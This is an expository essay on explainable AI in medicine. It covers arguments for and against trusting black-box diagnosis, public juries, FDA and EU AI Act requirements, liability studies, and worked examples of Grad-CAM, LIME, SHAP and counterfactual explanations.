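A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works in the brain, but can say why this patient is getting it. The patient has bipolar disorder, and lithium has helped people with that disorder in trials. A black-box diagnosis does not show how this patient's findings support the diagnosis. Prescribing lithium without knowing its mechanism is therefore a poor precedent for accepting a diagnosis without knowing its grounds. A defender of London could answer that a positive result from a well-tested network is itself a ground, as a laboratory result is. That is a fair answer for patients who resemble those in the tests. But a laboratory test usually measures a known substance, so a doctor can think of conditions that would distort the result, whereas the user of a black box may have no idea what could distort its score.

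Drugs also have to pass trials on patients before they reach the market, while developers have tested many diagnostic models only on stored records. This is an objection to how people use such models now, and London would agree with it, since he wants trials too. But a University of Toronto article about Hinton's views on medical AI quotes the opinion that diagnostic and predictive tools are "not reasonably subject to the same type of testing" as treatments, although they need careful validation. People who take this view can't also rely on the comparison with drugs, because the trials are what justify using a drug that nobody understands.

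Hinton's choice compares cure rates, which differ from diagnostic accuracy because a model can diagnose a disease correctly without improving any patient's health. Cure rates are also averages, so the surgeon with the higher rate may be worse for some patients. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have had an earlier operation that makes surgery harder. The AI surgeon cures 78 of the 80 other patients and 12 of these 20, or 90 in total. The human cures 63 of the 80 and 17 of the 20, or 80 in total. A patient with an earlier operation should choose the human, whose cure rate for that group is 85 percent, compared with 60 percent for the AI. But to make that choice, the patient needs separate cure rates for the two groups, not an explanation from the AI surgeon. If the AI were better in both groups, Hinton's conclusion would hold.

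Computational reliabilism has the same problem. The diabetes network is reliable for adults with type 1 diabetes in general but unreliable for those who are over 50 and overweight. A 56-year-old patient with type 1 diabetes and a high BMI belongs to both groups. The doctor should use the network's reliability for the narrower group, but someone must have measured it first, and every patient also belongs to even narrower groups for which nobody has. Durán and Jongsma recognise part of this problem when they note that Watson for Oncology, an AI system for cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

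Other critics want trust to rest on more than accuracy. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise replies to London by Christian Herzog and by Florian Boge and Axel Mosig. Herzog argues that trust also involves justification, transparency and accountability. Boge and Mosig want explanations in medicine to meet scientific standards, so that people can test them, show them to be false and connect them to hypotheses about causes. A list that ranks BMI as the largest contributor to a score would not meet those standards, because it contains no claim about what causes type 1 diabetes.

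*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that the charge of lethal prejudice applies instead to those who put accuracy first. Its reason is that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a model benefits patients only if people act on it sensibly. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors alone are right about 85 percent of patients. If they follow a black box with 98 percent accuracy half of the time, whether or not it is right, they will be right about 91.5 percent. If they follow an interpretable model with 95 percent accuracy nine times out of ten, they will be right about 94 percent. The advantage would disappear if doctors learned to follow the black box more often, so the argument concerns their present habits, not what they ought to demand. It also assumes that the interpretable model is less accurate, which is not always true.

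### What patients choose

Doctors say they want explanations, but in surveys they rarely have to trade accuracy for them. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put that choice to members of the British public in two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, held in 2019. Each jury had 18 people, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing what they had heard. The jurors then chose between three systems in each of four situations. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

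| Votes of the 36 jurors | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Beforehand, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions to machines as the machines improved. In the medical cases, they thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to a lottery, in which "you just need to know that you won". For jobs and criminal justice, the jurors wanted explanations because people could learn from them and do better next time, and because the jurors suspected that the data was biased.

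These votes are good evidence that informed people will give up explanations to get better medical results when they face the choice directly. They don't show that patients want their doctors to go without reasons. The juries considered explanations for the people affected by a decision, and a patient who doesn't want to hear how a stroke detector works may still want the doctor to be able to check it. Some jurors worried that doctors would rely on the system too much and lose their skills, and others asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to reflect real systems. Witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. This difference could have influenced the votes.

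More recent work suggests that patients and doctors differ less than the juries might imply. Researchers examined how both groups decide whether to trust a medical AI's estimates and found that patients and doctors alike cared mostly about accuracy and validity. Both groups were more interested in where the training data came from and whether it was relevant than in how the algorithm computed its results.

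Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, argues that patients rarely need a description of the algorithm. She suggests telling them what the system recommends, how confident it is, in practical terms, which patient groups it performs poorly for, and what the alternatives are. Between 22 and 58 percent of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information, so more technical detail could leave many patients worse informed.

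### What the law requires in December 2026

US law on medical software treats reasons as a route to an exemption. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 provides that decision software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
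3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

A network that reads X-rays or retinal photographs cannot qualify, however well its outputs are explained, because it analyses images. The diabetes network uses ordinary record data and might qualify, but its single label is a problem. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) does not count a specific diagnostic output as support for a decision. The FDA says it will not enforce the rules for devices when only one option is clinically appropriate, for instance because the alternative diagnoses are highly improbable, and the software meets the other conditions. But in the earlier example of 1,000 adults, almost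 one in six of those flagged does not have type 1. A screen that listed both types of diabetes with their probabilities would therefore probably fit the exemption better than the label "probable type 1 diabetes".

To enable independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the method, the underlying data and the validation results, including groups in which performance varies or is untested. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. Most of this information concerns how the model works in general and how well it has done in tests. The FDA adds that it helps a professional to see how the logic applied to the patient, but the guidance is not binding and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. It is therefore unclear whether a black-box model with excellent documentation would pass. FDA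 Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says that the disclosure requirements in the previous version of the guidance, from 2022, seemed "virtually impossible to meet".

The FDA does not accept that professionals can independently review software for urgent decisions. They would have too little time, and time pressure makes people more likely to over-rely on an automated suggestion. A sepsis alarm therefore still counts as a device even if it gives reasons. Software that fails any of the four conditions can still reach the market, but its manufacturer must follow the FDA's rules for devices.

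Under the European Union's AI Act, many diagnostic networks will count as high-risk systems because they are medical devices. Manufacturers will have to make these networks transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and supply instructions that state the networks' accuracy and known limits. They will also have to design each network so that a person can oversee it, understand its limits and disregard its output. These duties do not require a manufacturer to use an interpretable model or to attach an explanation to every diagnosis.

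None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, was in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027.

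The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act is narrower than Ankolekar suggests in describing the Act as giving patients legal grounds to seek explanations. It covers decisions based on AI systems with listed high-risk uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, but not those based on systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The 38-year-old man probably could not invoke it against the diabetes network. Patients who can invoke it may ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, but this falls short of an explanation of how a network computed its score. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter but depends on the classification of high-risk systems in those sections, so it is unclear whether it applies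 before December 2027.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, and the regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. A doctor normally makes the final diagnosis, so most clinical AI falls outside these rules. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can paradoxically weaken their claim to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient might use the same reasoning against a clinic whose doctors always follow the model.

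### Whom jurors blame

Courts generally ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, and in US malpractice cases a jury often decides. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation of unusual care and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Following an AI's advice is therefore not always the riskier choice for a doctor.

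In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI made mistakes tended to make them less likely to hold the radiologist liable. Participants in both experiments read short case descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together, so the size of these effects in court is uncertain.

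A doctor who overrules a model has good reason to record why and to know the model's error rates. The model's explanation could help or harm the doctor's defence. A radiologist who ignored an alert and missed a tumour could show that the decision was sensible if the heat map had highlighted a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, but the miss would be harder to excuse if it had highlighted the tumour.

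## How do methods that explain a finished model work, and can they be trusted?

A heat map that highlighted the tumour should count against the radiologist only if the network responded to the tumour. Whether the map shows this depends on the method used to draw it. Heat maps are one kind of post-hoc explanation, and the table lists the main methods.

| Method | Question it answers | What the doctor sees |
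|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat maps, including Grad-CAM | Which parts of this image raised the score? | The image with the influential areas in colour |
| LIME | Which features matter most for patients very similar to this one? | A short list of features with weights for and against the diagnosis |
| SHAP | How far did each feature move the score away from the average? | A bar for each feature, with the bars adding up to the difference |
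| Counterfactuals | What change would flip the label? | A sentence such as "With a BMI of 31, the label would have been type 2" |
| Similar-case retrieval | Which past patients produce similar values inside the network? | Past cases with their confirmed diagnoses |

### Heat maps

The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Developers already compute gradients during training to find out how each weight affects the error, and the same calculation works for pixels. The program colours each pixel according to the size of its gradient. The result is often a scatter of dots that is hard to read. It can also miss the region that led to the diagnosis. For example, a large white shadow on an X-ray may have pushed the score so high that a little more white makes no difference, so the gradient there is close to zero.

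Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that gives smoother maps. It uses the last layers of an image network, which contain a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain the score y for a disease c, the program first works out how much each feature map A^k matters. It takes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of the map and averages over the Z cells:

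α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight α_k, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of +0.5 and −0.2. A cell with the values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it lights up. A cell with the values 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the method sets to zero. The doctor therefore sees where the evidence for the disease is, but sees none of the evidence against it.

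The map is also much coarser than the X-ray. The network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) takes images of 320 by 320 pixels and ends in feature maps of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. The program enlarges and smooths the grid before laying it over the X-ray, which makes the map look more precise than it is. A small nodule, the rib in front of it and a stray mark could all fall under the same patch of red.

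### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many altered copies of a patient's data by withholding some of the features. It runs the model on every copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to the model's outputs f by minimising

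Σ weight × (f − g)²

with a limit on how many features g may use. For an image, the features are patches of similar pixels, and the program withholds a patch by greying it out. In the researchers' own illustration, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue against it.

The result depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model. Imagine a simplified diabetes network with two features, young age and low C-peptide (the sign that a patient makes little insulin). Its invented scores for a patient who has both are:

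| Features the network receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Young age only | 0.30 |
| Low C-peptide only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If all four rows count equally, the best-fitting sum gives young age a weight of 0.30 and low C-peptide a weight of 0.50. The fit can instead concentrate on copies close to the patient by cutting a copy's influence to a quarter for each withheld feature. For the same network, the weights then become 0.36 and 0.56, which add up to 0.92, although the score rose by only 0.80.

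Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model behaves very irregularly even for patients similar to this one, no simple sum will match it. Patches also cannot express a reason that concerns the whole image. Their example is a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". A medical counterpart would be a network that responds to how a hospital compresses its X-rays. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling users how well the simple sum fits the model, so they could at least tell when an explanation is poor.

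### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME's weights were a matter of judgement and proposed a principled choice. Their method, SHAP, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payment fairly among players who earned it together. The players here are the features, and the payment is the difference between the patient's score and the average score. With M features, the share of feature i is

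φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the score to expect when only those features are known. In words, the program adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score rises when feature i arrives, and averages this over all possible orders. Two features have only two orders:

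| Order | Young age adds | Low C-peptide adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| C-peptide first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The doctor sees a bar of 0.30 for age and a bar of 0.50 for C-peptide, which together account for the whole rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. Each bar is an average of the feature's effects in the two possible orders, and matches neither of them. Low C-peptide added 0.40 before the network had the patient's age and 0.60 afterwards. The bars don't show that each feature matters more when the network also has the other.

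Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only contributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's contribution must not shrink when the model changes to depend on it at least as much. This is an advantage over LIME, but the numbers still depend on which patients someone chooses to define the average. If the comparison group consists of young people, the starting score is already 0.30, so age gets nothing and low C-peptide gets 0.60. Both explanations are correct because they compare the patient with different groups, first with everybody and then with people of the same age.

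Computing exact Shapley values is also impractical for most medical models. The model that Brusini and colleagues used to find misclassified diabetes has 347 predictors, which can form more than 10¹⁰⁴ groups. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard (no known method is fast for every large model) and that the usual general-purpose approximations assume that the features are independent. Faster exact methods exist for some types of model, such as decision trees.

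### Contributions are not causes

The bars show what moved the network's score, but a doctor could easily misread the bar of 0.50 as a statement about what causes the disease. Low C-peptide is a result of type 1 diabetes, not a cause of it. Being young doesn't cause the disease either, although it makes type 1 a more likely explanation for high blood sugar. The network would give the same score to a patient whose C-peptide was low for another reason, such as pancreatic surgery. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in medicine but agree that we can learn about causes from an explanation only if the model itself represents them.

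A study of type 1 diabetes shows how tempting it is to draw conclusions about a disease from an explanation of a model. In *Transparent Machine Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Diagnosis from Gene Expression Data*, Carotenuto, Pentangelo and colleagues (2025) trained three models to distinguish children who had or were developing type 1 diabetes from healthy children, based on how active certain genes were in their blood cells. The most accurate model, at 80.8 percent, was a support vector machine, which is not a neural network but is similarly hard to follow. The other two, both built from decision trees, reached 79.5 percent.

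SHAP plots for the three models put a gene called PTPRN2 among the strongest influences, with low activity pointing towards type 1. The top gene in the support vector machine was HLA-DQB1, which mattered less in the other models. A second method, Anchor, searched for if-then rules that nearly guarantee a prediction. One rule combined low activity of both these genes with high activity of a third, IL21. It held in every case it covered, but that was only 4 percent of the data. A broader rule, which predicted "healthy" from high PTPRN2 activity alone, covered 25 percent of the data with 85 percent precision.

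Carotenuto and colleagues argue that the agreement between these results and known diabetes genes supports the models' biological plausibility. But before training, they had restricted the inputs to genes that a reference database links to type 1 diabetes, so SHAP could not have ranked any other kind of gene first. The plots also can't show whether low PTPRN2 activity helps cause the disease or results from it, since many of the children were already ill when they gave blood. And models of almost equal accuracy had different top genes, as expected if the ranking describes each model and not the disease.

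### Counterfactuals and similar cases

Instead of dividing up the score, a program can look for the smallest change that would have produced a different label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such counterfactuals as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) gives the original formula, in which the program searches for the altered patient c that minimises

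L(h(c), y) + d(x, c)

Here x is the actual patient, c is the altered one, h(c) is the model's output for c, and y is the target label. L penalizes missing that label, and d is the distance between x and c.

For the 38-year-old man with a score of 0.83, the program might find two changes that bring the score below 0.5. Either his BMI would have to be 31 instead of 22, or his age would have to be 56. If BMI typically varies among patients by about 5 units and age by about 15 years, the change in BMI is 1.8 times the typical variation and the change in age only 1.2 times, so the program reports age. If it compared the raw numbers instead, it would report BMI, because 9 is less than 18. The doctor normally sees only one explanation and doesn't know there was another.

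Unlike the methods above, counterfactuals can be checked by a doctor, who only has to enter the changed value. But a correct counterfactual reveals little about how the rest of the man's record contributed to his score, and it isn't medical advice. Wachter and colleagues had decisions such as loans in mind, where an applicant who earns more may get a different answer. If the man gained weight, the model's label might change to type 2 while his immune system kept destroying his insulin-producing cells.

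Similar-case retrieval gives the doctor past cases to compare instead of numbers. A program runs the new X-ray through the network and records the values in one of the last layers. The convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues used has 1,024 values in that layer. The program has the same list of values for each stored X-ray, and it displays the cases whose lists are closest to the new one. A radiologist can judge these much as they would judge a colleague's past cases, but has to guess what makes them similar. If five retrieved X-rays all contain the same kind of shadow and all come from the same portable scanner, the radiologist can't tell from the display which similarity led the program to select them.

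### Do heat maps depend on the model at all?

A convincing heat map could in principle have very little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and drawing a new map at each stage. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explained the original network should degrade as well.

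Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps sharp. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that traces outlines. On a chest X-ray, a method of this kind could trace the heart and ribs even if the network had never learned anything about disease.

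Some maps would have passed the test if judged only by eye. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original map at all.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. The medical equivalent would be training a network on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and finding that its heat maps still looked reasonable.

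*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the task, so they are not conclusive for any method. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object. This time guided backpropagation passed, as plain gradients did. Failures are hard to see in images with a single object in the middle, because almost any method will highlight the object.

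### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Another way to test a heat map is to compare it with the area an expert would mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. They compared these outlines with heat maps from seven methods and, because experts don't fully agree with each other, with the markings of a separate group of radiologists. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point lay inside the outline.

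Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29.4 percent worse than the radiologists', and the overlap between its highlighted areas and the outlines was about a quarter worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 65.9 percent worse. But for two findings, collapsed and consolidated lung tissue, Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines was better than that of the second group of radiologists.

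The network was excellent at recognising devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on the map landed on the device in only 35.7 percent of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the network or the method is at fault when this happens. The network may recognise a pacemaker from a wire some distance away, in which case the map is right to highlight the wire. Similarly, if a network relies on a shortcut, a faithful map should miss the outlined disease. Comparing maps with outlines therefore measures whether a doctor can use a heat map to locate disease, not whether the map shows the network's reasons.

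### When explanations disagree

Doctors usually see one explanation, but developers who compute several often find that the explanations conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed encountered this in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that data scientists in this position have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any. It proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

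Some disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. If a man's C-peptide is so low that a slight change in it wouldn't affect his score, its gradient is zero. SHAP, which compares him with the average patient, may still give C-peptide the largest bar. Both results are accurate, but a doctor who knew only that "the explanation" had ranked C-peptide last would wrongly conclude that it was unimportant to the man's score.

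Explanation methods disagree on current medical networks too. Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to two chest X-ray networks and measured how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which images had the most concentrated explanations, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.79 depending on the hospital. LIME's correlation with the other two was between 0.06 and 0.45. For the other network, a vision transformer, which is a newer type that processes an image as a set of patches, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, at 0.51 to 0.62, while Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with either, at 0.08 to 0.22. A hospital that replaced its network with a newer type might also have to change its explanation method.

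### Can a heat map warn of a mistake?

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heat maps look wrong when the network is wrong, which is what doctors would most like them to do. They trained both networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and the site, between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so doctors would have had many errors to catch.

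The team divided the share of a map's heat that fell inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. If 80 percent of the heat lies in a chest that covers half the image, the result is 1.6, and evenly spread heat gives 1. For the convolutional network, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false findings. The table compares how well this ratio and the network's confidence (how far its score exceeded the threshold) separated correct findings from false ones. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

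| Convolutional network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted errors modestly, and the heat map did not predict them at all at two of the three sites. Adding the heat map to confidence raised the AUC by at most 0.011 for either network, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUC for the convolutional network. The team had set the combined rule on NIH images, where flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be false, but in Hanoi such flags were more likely to be correct. Much of this reversal probably reflects the different mix of findings at each hospital.

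The failure occurs because a network raises a confident false alarm when something in the chest strongly resembles disease, and the heat map then highlights that part of the chest, as it would for real disease. The map may well be faithful in such a case. Both networks' maps also passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, changing almost completely when the team randomised the final layer. A method can evidently depend on the model as it should and still give no sign that the model is wrong.

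This test can't detect heat that falls inside the chest but in the wrong lung. A radiologist might notice that, but none took part. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain errors, so some of the "false" findings there were probably real. LIME and SHAP, which the team tested on smaller samples, did no better overall, so the result doesn't seem specific to Grad-CAM.

Developers often offer weaker evidence for their maps. *PulmoX-Net* (2026), which describes a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, reports that clinicians rated its Grad-CAM maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. In 93 percent of the maps, the highlighted area lay wholly or partly on the lungs or chest. But the clinicians reviewed only 100 images, all of which the network had classified correctly. If the maps for misclassified images would have scored just as high, the rating doesn't help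 a doctor decide which diagnoses to doubt.

### The "false hope" argument

Results like these support an earlier paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the reasoning, explanations can help examine a model's general behaviour, but a doctor usually cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and so relies on an unwarranted intuition.

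For example, a heat map might highlight part of the right lung, where the radiologist notices a faint shadow and concludes that the network responded to it. But the map shows only a location, and the radiologist has supplied the reason. The network may instead have responded to the edge of a rib or the texture of the image there. If no shadow is visible, the radiologist may decide that the network has detected something too subtle for people to see. The radiologist cannot check either interpretation from the map, so the map cannot justify the network's decision. Boris Babic and colleagues made a related objection in the same year. They called what users gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

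Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mainly concerns images, because a doctor can interpret an entry in a patient's record but not a single pixel. If an explanation singles out BMI and glucose, the doctor knows what these are and can judge whether they are sensible grounds for the output. The doctor can also spot a worrying laboratory result that the model treated as harmless. This is a good reply, and it applies to the diabetes network, but it shows only that the doctor can understand the explanation, not that the explanation is faithful.

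The stronger reply is that explanations are useful to developers, who look at many cases and can follow up what they find. Ribeiro and colleagues give an early example, a program that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Developers could not have found this problem from the accuracy figure, and it was a good reason not to trust the program.

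An explanation method does not have to be right every time for this kind of work. Suppose a network relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of its X-rays, and a heat map finds the mark in only 60 percent of cases. A developer who looks at 100 maps will see the corner highlighted about 60 times and investigate. A doctor with one patient has a 40 percent chance of seeing a map that shows nothing wrong. The maps only suggest where to look. To prove that the network relies on the mark, the developer can then cover or swap the marks and measure whether the scores change, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID networks.

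Ghassemi and colleagues can accept all this, since they object to using explanations for single patients. Cinà and colleagues want doctors to use explanations too, not just developers. They point out that doctors who see odd explanations can report them, which helps to uncover faults that appear only after a model is in use. They add that an explanation is one piece of information among several, like a scan or a blood test. The comparison with a blood test is too generous at present, because laboratories know how often their tests are wrong, while no one can tell a doctor how often a heat map is wrong.

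### What is still immature

That figure is missing because researchers have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that nobody knows what the correct map for a real network is. Researchers can build artificial tasks with a known answer, such as the images with two objects, but a method that works on those may fail on mammograms. Cinà and colleagues consider the lack of an objective standard a valid criticism and hope that shared benchmarks will help.

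Explanations can also be unstable. LIME can give different reasons for the same patient and the same model on a second run, because the altered copies it generates vary by chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that this sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to it. Noise in the input can also distort explanations, and people can deliberately manipulate them. Researchers are working on error margins for Shapley values, which would at least show doctors when the ranking of two factors could be due to chance.

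Correlated inputs are a particular problem in medical records, where many entries measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a network receives both HbA1c and average glucose but uses only HbA1c and, for simplicity, that the two always rise and fall together. The network's average score is 0.10, and one patient's score is 0.90. Either value alone is enough to predict the patient's score, so SHAP, as originally defined, splits the difference of 0.80 equally and gives glucose a contribution of 0.40 even though the network ignores it.

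The usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent and gives HbA1c the full 0.80. That is the right answer here, but the program has to run the network on combinations that no patient in this example has, such as a very high HbA1c with normal glucose. A network's output for impossible patients can be almost anything, and with a more complicated network those outputs would distort the bars. The developer has to choose between a version that credits unused inputs and one that relies on unrealistic data, and the doctor's screen doesn't normally show which one the developer chose.

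Finally, few clinicians have evaluated these methods. In a review of studies on explanations in medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues rejected 90 papers at the last stage, more than they kept, because no health professional had assessed the explanations. They described this evidence as methodologically fragile and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' wider healthcare review excluded 84 of 274 papers because they included no evaluation with users.

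Even when studies consult clinicians, they often collect only ratings. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 20 participants rated the usefulness of Grad-CAM at three or more out of five, and six rated it lower because they worried that explanations could be inaccurate or bias them. Despite this limited evidence, clinical practices that use AI to read chest X-rays and similar images already rely on heat maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

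## Can a model be built that gives its real reasons?

A clinic that relies on heat maps has to trust both the network and the program that draws the maps. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argued that when a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should use a model that people can follow from the start. Such a model doesn't need a second program to explain it, because its calculation is the explanation.

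Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they have to be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the black box in every respect could simply replace it. One that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong for the other 10 percent of patients, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are. Even an explanation model that gives the same outputs as the black box may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so the simple model could have used race to reproduce their effect on the scores.

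This argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A statement about one patient can be much simpler than the network and still be exactly true. For example, the network would have labelled the man of 38 type 2 if his BMI had been 31. Rudin answers that such statements don't help people combine the model's output with facts the model never received.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

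Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for records whose entries mean something to people, such as age or a test result. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The program that found the rules minimised

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

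where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Her team gained more by reading its models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them.

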